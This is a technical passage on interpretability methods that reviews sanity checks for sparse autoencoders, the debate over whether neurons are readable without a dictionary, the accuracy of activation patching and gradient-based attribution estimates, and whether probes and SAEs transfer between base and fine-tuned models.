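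Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, tested sparse autoencoders (SAEs) on artificial activations built from known directions. They drew 3,200 random directions in a space of 100 dimensions, built each activation from about 20 of them, and trained four kinds of SAE with exactly 3,200 entries. They scored reconstruction by explained variance, where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than always guessing the average activation.

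When all 3,200 directions were equally common, three of the four designs reached an explained variance of about 0.67 but recovered almost none of the directions. BatchTopK, one of the three, found 3. The fourth design, TopK, found 99.9%, so the data contained enough information to recover them. When some directions were far rarer than others, as in real text, all four designs reached an explained variance of about 0.71. TopK recovered 43% of the directions and the others 7% to 9%, nearly all of them among the most frequent.

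The artificial data may be harder than real data in one respect. The number of active directions is a fifth of the number of dimensions, whereas the same researchers' SAEs for Gemma-2-2B typically used 160 entries in 2,304 dimensions, or 7%. Even so, the experiment shows that an SAE can get a respectable reconstruction score when its dictionary is almost entirely wrong.

### A test borrowed from image classifiers

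Nobody has a list of a real model's true features, so researchers need an indirect test. The best-known one comes from work on saliency maps for image classifiers. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) found in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* that some of these maps did not depend on either the model or its training data.

*Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023), a textbook, describes two of their tests. In the first, the experimenter randomizes the network's weights layer by layer, from the output back towards the input, and checks whether the map changes. In the second, they train a network on shuffled labels, so that it can't learn anything meaningful about the images, and check that the map no longer highlights the parts that matter for the real task.

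Maps made from plain gradients changed a great deal when the weights changed. Another method, which multiplies the gradient at each pixel by the pixel's value, kept the outline of a bird visible throughout. This can happen because a black pixel has the value zero, so its score is zero whatever the weights are, and part of the picture survives in the map. Adebayo and colleagues compared such methods to edge detectors, which pick out outlines without any model or training data.

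According to *Is Task-Agnostic Explainable AI a Myth?* (2023), only two of the tested methods passed fully. Many produced sensible-looking maps for a handwritten zero even when the network had been trained on random labels and classified no better than chance. For some methods, the maps from before and after randomisation looked alike but differed numerically, so whether a method passes can depend on how the maps are compared.

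If a method gives the same result for a trained network and a random one, that result can't be evidence of what the trained network learned. Getting different results is much weaker evidence that the method works, because an explanation can change with the weights and still be wrong. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* extends the argument to probes, SAEs and even causal methods, and recommends testing every finding against an explicit alternative.

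### Autoencoders trained on random networks

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) ran this test on SAEs in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*. They took Pythia language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters and trained SAEs on the residual stream of five versions of each.

| Version | What differs from the trained model |
|---|---|
| Trained | Nothing |
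| Randomised, including embeddings | Every weight matrix is Gaussian noise with the original's mean and variance |
| Randomised, excluding embeddings | The same, but the embedding and unembedding keep their trained values |
| Step 0 | The weights are those saved before training began |
| Noise control | The weights are trained, but each token's embedding is a new random vector every time it appears |

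The SAEs were TopK with 32 active entries, and each dictionary had 64 times as many entries as the residual stream has coordinates. Llama 3.1 70B wrote a description of each of 100 random entries per SAE, based on the texts that activated the entry. The model then received texts with certain tokens marked and predicted, from the description alone, whether the marks were in the right places. An entry counts as interpretable if the model can do this reliably.

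On Pythia-6.9B, the scores for the trained and random versions overlapped, while the noise control stayed near chance. Reconstruction for the random versions was also generally much closer to the trained model than to the control. The labels did separate trained from random versions to some extent on the smallest models, but the gap narrowed as model size increased. In a test on two of the smaller models, training SAEs on ten times as much text gave similar results.

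The way the weights are randomised also matters. Replacing the trained weights with noise of the same mean and variance gave results closer to the trained model than the starting weights did, especially in larger models. Heap and colleagues suspect this is because training changes the size of the weights, and their noise preserves the trained size. A comparison with the starting weights alone could therefore make an SAE look better than it is.

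The usual check of putting the rebuilt activation back into the model doesn't work in this test, because a random network can't predict text to begin with.

### Is the SAE wrong, or the score?

An SAE trained on a random network may be describing that network accurately. Suppose the input to a layer is a sparse combination $z$ of directions, stored as the columns of a matrix $D$, plus a little noise $\varepsilon$. Multiplying by any weight matrix $W$ gives

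$$W x = (W D)\,z + W\varepsilon$$

The same sparse numbers $z$ remain, paired with new directions. A random layer therefore passes on the structure of its input, and an SAE can find that structure. Heap and colleagues' toy experiments suggest that random layers may also make their outputs sparser than their inputs, but the experiments don't establish which effect matters more in transformers.

In one of their examples, an entry from a randomised Pythia-6.9B responded to the token "lat" in a web address for the *Los Angeles Times*, in "superlativeness" and in the surname "Dovlatov". Another, from the step-0 model, responded to "trainers" whether the text was about tennis coaches, simulators or running shoes. Such entries get higher label scores because each responds to one token, which makes them easy to predict.

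The researchers measured how widely each entry's activation was spread over tokens. If $p_i$ is the share of its activation that falls on token $i$, the entropy is $-\sum_i p_i \log_2 p_i$. An entry that responds only to "trainers" has an entropy of 0 bits, and one that responds equally to eight tokens has 3 bits. Entropy rose with depth in the trained models but tended to stay low in the random ones.

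High entropy alone isn't a good sign, because the noise control had it too. On Pythia-6.9B, the trained model stood out for a group of entries that responded to many different tokens and still had descriptions that predicted their responses well. Averaging the label scores hides this group. So the experiment is more damaging to the score than to the method, and Heap and colleagues say that SAEs on trained models may capture a good deal that those on random models don't.

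Heap and colleagues cite two earlier comparisons with results more favorable to SAEs. In one-layer transformers, label scores clearly separated trained networks from random ones. In chess models, SAEs extracted far more structure from trained networks than from random ones. They suggest the subject matter explains the chess result. A concept in language is often rare and tied to particular words, so a random network can pass it along, but a chess concept such as a knight fork needn't appear in the input in that form.

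### Random dictionaries on a trained network

Korznikov and colleagues left the network alone and randomised part of the SAE. They compared ordinary SAEs with three restricted versions, mainly at layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B:

- With a frozen decoder, the dictionary directions are random and never change, but the encoder can learn when to use them.
- With a frozen encoder, random weights determine what each entry responds to, and only the thresholds and the decoder can learn.
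- With a soft-frozen decoder, the directions can move, but must keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with their random starting points.

The table shows results for the BatchTopK design with 160 active entries. Concept detection is the accuracy of a probe that recognises properties such as a text's sentiment or programming language from only the one or five most relevant entries. Causal editing tests whether swapping entries can change one fact about a subject, such as the country Paris is in, without changing others, such as the language people speak there.

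| SAE | Explained variance | Detection, one entry | Detection, five entries | Causal editing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.852 | 0.721 | 0.849 | 0.720 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.785 | 0.659 | 0.723 | 0.728 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.570 | 0.692 | 0.797 | 0.554 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.475 | 0.638 | 0.731 | 0.641 |

On automatic labelling, the soft-frozen version scored 0.88 and the fully trained one 0.90. The frozen encoder did much worse, with only about 30% of its entries scoring above 0.7. The best entries from both restricted versions still included plausible concepts, such as expressions about future deadlines and words for kindness.

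Korznikov and colleagues conclude that the standard scores aren't enough to show that an SAE has found meaningful features. That seems right, but the soft-frozen version is less random than it sounds. A vector with a cosine similarity of 0.8 to its starting point can still have a similarity of 0.6 to almost any other direction, because $0.8^2 + 0.6^2 = 1$. Two random vectors in 2,304 dimensions typically have a similarity of about 0.02. The researchers calculate that an entry has practically no chance of reaching a similarity of 0.8 with a given true feature, but an entry that reaches 0.6 has still learned a great deal. The two fully frozen versions are therefore more informative baselines, though even they train the half that isn't frozen.

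The causal editing scores also need a baseline. The score averages how often the intended fact changes with how often the others stay the same, so an edit that did nothing would get 0 on the first part and close to 1 on the second, for an average near 0.5. One frozen version on Llama-3-8B had zero explained variance and detected concepts only at chance, yet it scored 0.485, compared with 0.527 for the fully trained SAE of the same design. At layer 19 of Gemma-2-2B, every version scored between 0.49 and 0.52. The test could hardly distinguish the dictionaries at these two sites, so a tie at either site is little evidence about their quality. The test could distinguish them at layer 12, where the frozen decoder scored only slightly above the baseline.

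The fully trained SAE had significantly higher explained variance than the partly random one in all 30 comparisons, which covered every model, layer and design with three training runs. It was significantly better at concept detection with one dictionary entry in 21 of the 30, and at causal editing in 20. Explained variance therefore separates a trained dictionary from a partly random one, but on the artificial data it could be high even when the features were wrong, and on Pythia it differed little between trained and random networks.

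The last two experiments test different things, so an SAE can pass one and fail the other. The random-network experiment tests whether the structure came from training the model, and the random-dictionary experiment tests whether training the SAE made any difference.

### A second run finds a different dictionary

If an SAE recovered a fixed set of features, training it again from a different random start should recover the same ones. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, tested this on a feedforward block of Llama 3 8B, changing only the random seed. Only 30% of the roughly 131,000 dictionary entries were shared across seeds. They found the same phenomenon in three language models, on two datasets and with several SAE designs.

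TopK SAEs depended more on the seed than ReLU SAEs, even at the same level of sparsity. This is a drawback for anyone choosing TopK because of its strong results on the artificial data. Korznikov and colleagues also found that TopK's advantage disappeared on Gemma, where the frozen versions remained competitive with it.

An entry that appears in only one run may still be real. If a model had about 440,000 equally useful features and each SAE learned a random 131,000 of them, two runs would share about 30% of their entries even though every entry was real. Appearing in both runs also doesn't prove that an entry is something the model learned, because a detector for a common token could turn up every time. Paulo and Belrose recommend treating a dictionary as a useful way to break activations down rather than as a complete list of the features the model uses. A missing entry for deception, for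 example, is therefore very weak evidence that the model doesn't represent deception.

### Are neurons readable without a dictionary?

Researchers turned to SAEs because they thought neurons, the individual units inside a feedforward block, responded to too many unrelated things to be interpreted. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Anthropic, 2023), which helped to popularise the method, gives this reason. Its best-known example is a neuron in an image model that responds to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. The usual explanation is superposition, the idea that a network with more concepts than neurons uses the same neurons for unrelated concepts.

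Nick Cammarata, who helped find the original evidence for superposition, now thinks that he and others misread it. *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, his October 2026 essay, estimates that about 90% of "neuron poles" (the positive or negative side of a neuron's activation) in Qwen3-32B have one main job, and about 7% have two related jobs. He argues that when a neuron seems to respond to a muddle of things, they are mostly natural extensions of one idea. For example, a neuron that detected the letters "iy" came to detect "diy" and then "do it yourself" during training. He calls the essay a working hypothesis and warns that the 90% figure depends on how one treats weak activations and what counts as one job.

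Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, an Anthropic fellowship project, reach a similar view from neurons' outputs. Whenever a neuron fires, it adds a multiple of one fixed vector to the residual stream. One neuron in Llama 3.1 8B fires for two seemingly unrelated things, the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and the writer of the fourth Gospel, but adds "John" in both cases. In the cases they sampled, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less. They interpreted the output vectors with the J-lens, so this figure is subject to that lens's weaknesses, including its difficulty with concepts that have no token of their own.

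Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) report firmer measurements in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, the companion to Cammarata's essay. When they switched off the weakest 92.2% of expert-neuron activations in Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, the loss rose by only 2.9%. They also had AI agents write descriptions of neurons. Removing a neuron and replacing its strong activations with ones simulated from its description recovered 73% of the damage that could be repaired this way. This is a better test than a label score because it depends on how the neuron contributes to the model's predictions, and a random network has no useful predictions to damage. The researchers acknowledge that some neurons do mix unrelated concepts.

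Their sparsity result covers one model. A reply, *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026), measured how many neurons 23 open models need per token if the loss may rise by no more than 2.9%. In the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest. But larger models have many more neurons, so the number needed rose from about 14,000 to 286,000, which is too many for a person to read through to explain one token, even if each neuron has a clear label.

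The question is unsettled, and researchers at Anthropic disagree about it. Turner, Wu and Batson (2026), in *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, published three months before Shone and Dunlap's post, start from the view that neurons mix concepts. The answer may also depend on which part of the model is examined. Linsefors (2026), in *I don’t expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, expects superposition in the residual stream, where the need for compression is greater, but not in the neurons, where interference would add too much noise. If that's right, an SAE still has a purpose on the residual stream, because there are no neurons there to use instead.

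Training an SAE on feedforward blocks now needs to be justified over using their neurons directly. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found that neurons are as sparse a basis as SAE entries. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) report that neurons steered models about as well as trained methods did. Neurons detected harmful text better than keyword search, but usually worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples. Using neurons also removes one source of doubt, because there is no SAE training seed that could change the results.

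### Testing a dictionary on a new model

The most demanding comparison is with a copy of the model that keeps the trained embeddings but replaces all other weights with noise of the same mean and variance. An SAE trained on this copy still receives all the information from the tokens themselves, but nothing that the layers learned. Both SAEs should use the same settings and training text, and the comparison should cover several layers because the difference in token entropy grows with depth. Evidence of learned structure would be a group of entries that respond to many tokens, have accurate descriptions, and have no counterpart in the random copy.

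The frozen-decoder and frozen-encoder baselines take two more training runs. Korznikov and colleagues trained on 500 million tokens per run, which took about 12 hours on a single A100 GPU, so the extra runs are practical for a small model but not for the largest ones. They recommend running several seeds and judging the gap from the baselines separately on each measure instead of giving an overall pass or fail. It also helps to work out what a useless SAE would score on each measure, which is about 0.5 for causal editing.

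Many people download a finished SAE and can't retrain it, but they can still test the entries they plan to rely on by keeping the token the same and changing the context. If an entry labelled "sports shoes" responds just as strongly to "trainers" in a sentence about tennis coaches, it is detecting the word rather than the concept. They can also try a passage about running shoes that never uses the word "trainers", which should activate an entry for the concept but not a token detector.

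## Do patching and gradient estimates measure what they claim to?

A readable label on a neuron or dictionary entry doesn't show that the model's answer depends on that neuron or entry. Activation patching tests this by changing an activation and measuring what happens to the output. Attribution patching and direct logit attribution are substitutes that take less compute but need extra assumptions.

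### Three ways to measure a component's effect

Take the prompts "The Eiffel Tower is in" ($x$) and "The Colosseum is in" ($x'$), and let the score $\mathcal{L}$ be the logit of "Paris" minus the logit of "Rome". To patch a component $n$, such as an attention head, a researcher runs the first prompt but gives the head the output it had on the second. The effect is the change in the score:

$$I(n) = \mathcal{L}\big(x \mid n \leftarrow n(x')\big) - \mathcal{L}(x)$$

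A large fall suggests that the head carries information that distinguishes Paris from Rome. This interpretation assumes that some real input could produce the patched state, although one head now holds Rome's activation while the rest of the layer holds Paris's. It also assumes that later components don't compensate for the change.

Every patch needs its own run of the model. Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *AtP*, count 2.7 billion neuron activations that one could patch on a single 1,024-token prompt in Chinchilla 70B. Attribution patching estimates all the effects from two forward passes and one backward pass:

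$$\hat{I}(n) = \big(n(x') - n(x)\big) \cdot \frac{\partial \mathcal{L}(x)}{\partial n}$$

The estimate is accurate only if the score responds almost linearly between the two activations.

Direct logit attribution doesn't change anything in the model. It takes the vector $u_k$ that component $k$ added to the residual stream and calculates how much that vector contributes to the logit of a token $y$:

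$$\text{DLA}_y(k) = w_y \cdot \frac{\gamma \odot u_k}{\rho}$$

Here $w_y$ is the token's row of the unembedding, $\gamma$ is the final normalisation's learned scale and $\rho$ is its divisor on this prompt. The formula treats $\rho$ as fixed and ignores the component's effects through later layers.

### When the gradient misses the effect

The sigmoid, the S-shaped curve from the first section, has a slope of only 0.00247 at an input of 6. If a patch moves its input from 6 to −6, the gradient estimate of the change in its output is −12 × 0.00247, or about −0.03, while the true change is about −0.995. Starting from the other prompt doesn't expose the error, because the slope at −6 is the same and gives an estimate of the same size, more than thirty times too small.

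Attention heads can saturate in this way. If only one key changes, the softmax that sets the attention weights becomes a sigmoid. On Pythia-12B, Kramár and colleagues found many keys and queries that had large effects when patched but ranked low in attribution patching. Their improved method, AtP*, recalculates the attention weights exactly and uses the gradient only for the rest of the model. This takes less compute than two extra forward passes.

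AtP* also deals with effects that nearly cancel. Suppose a component raises the score by 10 directly and lowers it by 9 through later layers, for a total effect of 1. If the gradient overstates the second effect by 10%, the estimate is 10 − 9.9 = 0.1, a tenth of the true value. AtP* repeats the estimate, blocking the gradient through a different layer each time, and averages the absolute values of the results. Of the misses this corrected, the three worst had direct effects of 5.35, 12.2 and 0 times the total effect. The first two fit the cancellation explanation, but the third component had no direct effect, so it must have been missed for some other reason.

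*RelP* (Rezaei Jafari, Eberle and colleagues, 2025) replaces the gradient in attribution patching with coefficients from layerwise relevance propagation, the method behind the R-lens. The paper compares both estimates with real patches on 100 pairs of prompts in which the model has to name the person who receives an object. For the feedforward blocks of GPT-2 Large, the correlation with real patches was 0.006 for attribution patching and 0.956 for RelP. RelP also did better across the other seven models in the paper, which included Qwen2 and Gemma 2.

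The propagation rules give a large improvement on one task, but they still assume linearity. The rule for activation functions is exact when a patch sets the input to zero. If a patch instead moves the input of a SiLU from 6 to −6, the rule predicts that the output will change by −11.97, when the true change is −6. The usual rule for attention treats the attention weights as constants, so it assigns no effect to a component that acts only by changing those weights. AtP* was designed to recover these effects, so it's the better choice for queries and keys.

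Another fix, integrated gradients, averages the slope along the whole path between the two activations. In the sigmoid example, using the slopes at only four evenly spaced points (4.5, 1.5, −1.5 and −4.5) gives an estimate of −0.96.

*IG-Lens* (Nguyen, 2026) applies the idea to whole layers. The method integrates along a path through the model's hidden states, including the final normalisation and the softmax, so the layers' shares add up exactly to the change in a token's probability. But each share is just the logit-lens probability after a layer minus the probability before it. In the earlier toy model with rotated coordinates, the last layer would get a share of 0.86 for token A, although it only rotated the vector back. The exact sum is therefore no evidence that the individual shares are right. Nguyen acknowledges that the method leaves out a layer's effects through later layers, and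 proposes a comparison with real ablations but doesn't report one.

### Can the final normalisation stay fixed?

A component can change a token's score without writing anything in that token's direction. Suppose the final state is (3, 4), the normalisation divides it by its length, and token A's score is the first coordinate of the result. A's score is then 3/5 = 0.6. Direct logit attribution gives a component that wrote (0, 4) a contribution of zero to A's score, but removing that component leaves (3, 0) and raises the score to 1.

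One head among hundreds usually changes the length much less than this. The risk is greater for a whole layer, or for a component that writes to an outlier dimension. *Shared relations, specific choices* (2026) reports that freezing the divisor did not change the sign of the study's main effect, which was positive in Qwen2.5 and negative in Llama 3.2. This supports using the shortcut for the sign of an overall effect. The paper also reports one component in each model for which direct attribution and a derivative-based measure had opposite signs. Both could be correct, because attribution measures what a component wrote, while a derivative measures how the output responds to a change.

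Gema, Alex and Minervini (2026) took a bigger shortcut in *Logit-Contribution Scoring Identifies Non-Literal Retrieval Heads*, which studies six models from the Qwen3, Gemma-3 and OLMo-3.1 families. To find the attention heads that retrieve an answer from a passage worded differently from the question, they projected each head's output onto the answer's unembedding row and left out the final normalisation. They argue that this barely affects the ranking of heads at a given step, because every head has the same divisor. But the learned scale $\gamma$ varies by coordinate, so leaving it out can change the ranking. Multiplying $\gamma$ into the unembedding first avoids this problem with almost no extra computation.

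Checks on three models support the ranking only in part. On Gemma-3-27B, a version of the ranking corrected with a tuned lens still placed most high-scoring heads in layers 35 to 60, but added two heads at layer 11. The ten highest-scoring heads and the ten with the largest effects when patched had only two heads in common on Qwen3-8B and three on Gemma-3-12B. The high-scoring heads still mattered as a group on Qwen3-8B, where disabling the top 50 lowered the retrieval score from 0.401 to zero. Disabling random heads never lowered it below 0.358.

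These comparisons can't show how much of the disagreement comes from the normalisation, because patching also captures effects through later layers. Gema and colleagues also didn't run the patching comparison on OLMo-3.1. Computing the scores with and without the normalisation on the same prompts would isolate its contribution.

On OLMo-3, a different normalisation causes a bigger error. Like OLMo 2, the model normalises each block's output before adding it to the residual stream. *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* (2026) reports that when the attribution skipped this step, the heads' contributions added up to 3.05 times the value they should have reproduced. Including the step brought the ratio to 0.9999. Llama 3.1 has no such step, and its ratio was 1.0008 without correction.

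### Later layers that erase or compensate

Direct logit attribution credits a component for everything it writes, even if the next layer removes it. Patrawala, Feng and colleagues found that this happens often in *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* (2026). They compared the updates of neighbouring layers on about 100,000 tokens of text. In five of seven model families (Llama 3, OLMo, Mistral, Gemma and Qwen2), each layer's update tended to point partly against the previous one. The average cosine similarity was about −0.2, so if two updates have equal length, the second removes a fifth of the first.

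The erasure is selective. Across 50 cases where one layer opposed the layer before it, the later layer almost completely removed some of the strongest directions in the earlier update and strengthened others by about half. Suppose layer 10 adds 3 to the logit of "Paris" and layer 11 subtracts 2. Direct logit attribution would show layer 10 strongly promoting "Paris" and layer 11 suppressing it, although together they added just 1. Summing the contributions of adjacent layers before ranking them makes this mistake less likely.

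GPT-2 and Microsoft's Phi models didn't show the pattern. GPT-2 is also unusually easy to read with the logit lens, so someone who learns both tools on it will overestimate how well they work. The pattern comes from training, since in OLMo 7B it was absent 5% of the way through pretraining and visible by 21%.

Patching has the opposite problem, because later layers can hide the effect of a real contribution. When Patrawala and colleagues removed a layer's update from the next layer's input, the next layer often wrote in the direction of the missing update. This is a form of self-repair, like the "hydra effect" and the streams that could replace each other in the four-stream model. A small effect from a single patch therefore doesn't show that the model doesn't normally use the component. They caution that removing a whole update puts the model in a state that never occurs in ordinary use,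 so the compensation may have a different cause from the erasure.

### A direction that works only when patched

Researchers can also patch a single direction instead of a whole component. If $v$ is a vector of length 1, the patch replaces the activation's component along $v$ with its value from the other prompt:

$$h_{\text{patched}} = h(x) + \big(v \cdot h(x') - v \cdot h(x)\big)\,v$$

Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, showed that such a patch can succeed through a route the model doesn't normally use. Their simplest example is a network that copies its input. It turns $x$ into three hidden numbers, $(x, 0, x)$, and outputs twice the second plus the third. The first number has no effect on the output, and the second is always zero.

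We now patch along $(1, 1, 0)/\sqrt{2}$, taking the value from a run with an input of 5 and inserting it into a run with an input of 1. The hidden state changes from (1, 0, 1) to (3, 2, 1), and the output becomes 2 × 2 + 1 = 5. The third number normally carries the input to the output, and the patch left it unchanged, but the result makes the patched direction appear to carry the input. The patch used variation in the first number to activate the second, creating a state that no input can produce.

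They found a similar case in GPT-2 Small. In their test sentences, Mary and John go somewhere together and John then hands something over, so the model should name Mary as the recipient. Earlier work had traced how the model finds "Mary", and the feedforward block in layer 8 seemed to contribute very little. They trained one direction in that block, and another in the residual stream after the layer, so that patching either would make the model pick the wrong name. They then split each direction into a part that affects the output of certain later weights and a part that doesn't. These weights were the block's output matrix for the feedforward direction and, for the residual stream direction, the weights that later attention heads use to read the stream when selecting which name to copy. The table shows how much of the model's preference for the right name each patch removed. At 0% the preference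 was unchanged, and above 100% the model on average preferred the wrong name.

| What they patched | Feedforward block | Residual stream |
|---|---|---|
| Everything | −8% | 123.6% |
| The trained direction | 46.7% | 140.7% |
| Only the part the weights read | 13.5% | 127.5% |
| Only the part the weights ignore | 0% | 13.9% |

Without the ignored part, the direction in the residual stream kept most of its effect, but the direction in the feedforward block lost most of its effect. Patching the feedforward direction also had a large effect, even though patching the whole block slightly helped the model choose correctly.

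Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, object that this test also rejects good directions. In the copying network, the third hidden number clearly carries the input, but if you split its direction the same way, the part that the output weights read has only 20% of the full effect. They also count the feedforward patch as a failure to find anything, because it changed the model's answer in only 4.2% of cases. In a second experiment, on factual recall, Makelov and colleagues fitted each direction to a single pair of facts, so it may have learned only to return that one answer.

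The objection about the split is correct, so a large loss can't prove that a direction is an illusion. The low success rate is weaker evidence, because several components often contribute to the same task, and one of them may shift the logits without changing the answer. But the feedforward direction still fails a simpler comparison, since patching the whole block doesn't reproduce its effect. A trained direction should therefore work on examples that weren't used to fit it, and patching the whole component should shift the output the same way.

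### Routed experts and shared keys

In a mixture-of-experts model, a router scores the experts for each token and runs only the highest-scoring ones, so a small change in the scores can make the output jump. Suppose one expert runs at a time, expert 1 adds 2 to the answer's logit, and expert 2 subtracts 1. If the router scores them 0.51 and 0.49, a patch that swaps the scores lowers the logit by 3. The gradient treats the choice of expert as fixed, so it may predict almost no change. The jump is usually smaller in models that run many experts at once, because the experts near the cut-off tend to have low weights. Recording which experts run with and without the patch shows where these jumps could matter.

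Routing can also change how much each component contributes to the answer. *Sparsity Moves Computation* (2026) used direct logit attribution on small models trained on an addition task. Attention supplied about 60% of the correct answer's logit in models with routed experts and about 40% in models with an ordinary feedforward block. The models had no normalisation layers, so treating the normalisation divisor as fixed can't explain the difference. A list of important components from a dense model may therefore be a poor guide to a version with experts.

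The type of attention affects what counts as one component. In grouped-query attention, several query heads share one set of keys and values, called a KV head. Venkatesh (2026) compared Pythia, which uses standard attention, with Qwen2.5, which uses grouped-query attention, in *Architecture, Not Scale*. The table shows how many heads he had to remove, most important first, to reduce a model's performance by 80%.

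| Task | Pythia-1.4B | Pythia-6.9B | Qwen2.5-1.5B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Naming the recipient in a sentence | 2 | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| Continuing a repeated sequence | 22 | 28 | 6 | 6 |
| Recalling facts that the model knows | 36 | 4 | 1 | 1 |
| Recalling facts that all sizes know | 50 | 93 | 1 | 1 |

Venkatesh concludes that grouped-query attention concentrates a task in fewer heads, which would make large models easier to study. But removing a KV head disables every query head that shares it. Qwen2.5-1.5B has six query heads for each KV head, so six removals can disable up to 36 query heads, more than the 22 needed in Pythia-1.4B on the same task. On the recipient task, the five highest-ranked heads in Qwen2.5-1.5B all share one KV head, so the ranking may list the same removal five times.

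In the two larger Qwen models, the single heads whose removal destroyed factual recall were in the first layer, where removing a head could damage much more than recall. The controls don't rule this out because they removed heads in other layers. The two model families also differ in their training data, and Venkatesh gave them different prompt formats for the factual questions. He acknowledges that isolating the effect of attention would require matched models.

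Gema and colleagues' retrieval experiment suggests that a task can be spread across many heads even with grouped-query attention, which all six of their models use. They disabled each head by replacing its queries, which leaves the shared keys and values intact. Disabling the top five heads in Qwen3-8B lowered the retrieval score only from 0.401 to 0.321. This doesn't refute the earlier result, because retrieval is a different task, but it shows why a study should report whether it removed query heads or KV heads.

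### Testing the estimates on a new model

Two patches with known results can test the patching code. Replacing an activation with itself should change nothing. Replacing the whole residual stream at the last position, just before the final normalisation, with the one from another prompt should reproduce that prompt's next-token prediction exactly. For direct logit attribution, the contributions of the embedding and all the components, plus any constants, should add up to the model's actual logit. Checking this sum would catch an error like the one on OLMo-3.

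Gradient estimates should be compared with real patches on a random sample of components. Checking only the components with the highest estimates finds overestimates, but not important components with low estimates. The sample should include queries and keys as well as whole heads and feedforward blocks, because the errors differ between them. A scatter plot is more useful than a correlation alone, since one important component with an estimate near zero may barely affect the correlation.

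If only a few components out of thousands matter, a random sample will probably miss them. Kramár and colleagues suggest setting aside the components with high estimates and patching random subsets of the rest. If each subset contains half of the remaining components, any important component that the estimates missed will be in about half of the subsets. If patching many subsets has only small effects, the estimates probably haven't missed a component with a large effect, although effects within a subset can still cancel.

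A patching test also needs more than one kind of replacement activation. Zero is easy to use, but a component may never output anything close to zero. The average over many prompts is usually closer to its normal output, and an activation from a matched prompt is one the component actually produces. If a component appears to matter only when the replacement is zero, the effect may come from putting the model in an unusual state. Several matched prompts are better than one, because any one of them can differ from the original prompt in ways the researcher didn't intend.

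Compensation can be measured by patching the component twice. In the first run, the later layers respond normally. In the second, the outputs of all later components are held at their original values, so the change reaches the final state only through the residual stream. If the score falls by 1 in the first run and by 3 in the second, the later components made up for 2. Holding one later layer fixed at a time helps locate the compensation. Patching the compensating components together with the original one then tests whether they were hiding its effect.

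## Does a tool fitted on one training run work on another?

Developers often release several models with the same architecture, such as a base model trained on ordinary text and a chat model fine-tuned from it. A tuned lens, J-lens, probe or SAE fitted on one of them will run on the others without an error, because the models' vectors have the same length. Reusing the tool saves labelled data and compute, but its parameters still reflect the weights of the model it was fitted on.

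### What fine-tuning can change

There are good reasons to expect a probe to keep working after the model is fine-tuned. A probe gives an activation $h$ the score $w \cdot h + b$. If fine-tuning changes the activation by $\delta$, the score changes by $w \cdot \delta$, so a change at right angles to $w$ has no effect on the score. In a space with thousands of dimensions, most directions are nearly at right angles to any given $w$. Fine-tuning also tends to change the weights only slightly and to reuse directions the model already has.

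The part of the change along $w$ can still make the probe misclassify prompts. Suppose harmless prompts score −1, harmful ones score +1, and the probe flags anything above 0. If fine-tuning adds 1.5 to every score, harmful prompts still score higher than harmless ones, but the probe now flags both. The direction that separates the two groups can also rotate. After a rotation of 30 degrees, the gap between their average scores on the old probe is $\cos 30°$, or 87%, of the gap a realigned probe would measure.

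Lenses and SAEs use many directions, so they can fail in more ways. Fine-tuning can create a feature that has no entry in the old dictionary. Chat models also process formatting tokens that mark where each speaker's turn begins, and the activations there may be unlike any used to fit a tool on ordinary text.

### Reinforcement learning and chat training

Reinforcement learning alone produced the smallest changes. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (Tsatsos, 2026) compared several such models with their base models and found that activations on the same prompts had a cosine similarity of at least 0.9998. A tool fitted on the base model should therefore work almost perfectly on them. But these were open research checkpoints, and a much heavier training run could change a model more.

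*Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training* (2026) followed a 7-billion-parameter OLMo 3 model through 2,400 steps of reinforcement learning on code. The model's accuracy on a recall task fell from 0.590 to 0.510, while probe accuracy showed no trend. The researchers refitted the probes during the run, so the result suggests that the information stayed decodable, but it doesn't show that a probe fitted earlier would still work. In OLMo 2, the largest change in probe accuracy came earlier, during supervised fine-tuning of the base model.

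The tuned lens transferred fairly well from a base model to a fine-tuned version of it in one 2023 test. Belrose and colleagues applied maps trained on LLaMA 13B to Vicuna 13B, a chat model fine-tuned from it, using Vicuna's own unembedding. On ordinary text, the KL divergence from the final output was at most 0.3 bits per byte higher than with a lens trained on Vicuna. At about four bytes per English token, that maximum is more than one bit per token, which isn't negligible. On chat conversations, they found no significant difference.

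### Autoencoders that still fit but fire differently

In *SAEs (usually) Transfer Between Base and Chat Models*, Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues (2024) trained SAEs on a middle layer of the base and chat versions of three models, then applied each SAE to the other version. The base SAEs worked well on the chat versions of Mistral-7B and Qwen 1.5 0.5B.

On Mistral, the SAE trained on the base model recovered 98.85% of the chat model's loss, and the SAE trained on the chat model recovered 99.01%. The two figures are close partly because 0% is defined as the loss with the whole activation set to zero, which raises the loss from 1.70 to 10.37. Explained variance differs more, at 60.9% for the base SAE and 69.2% for the chat SAE.

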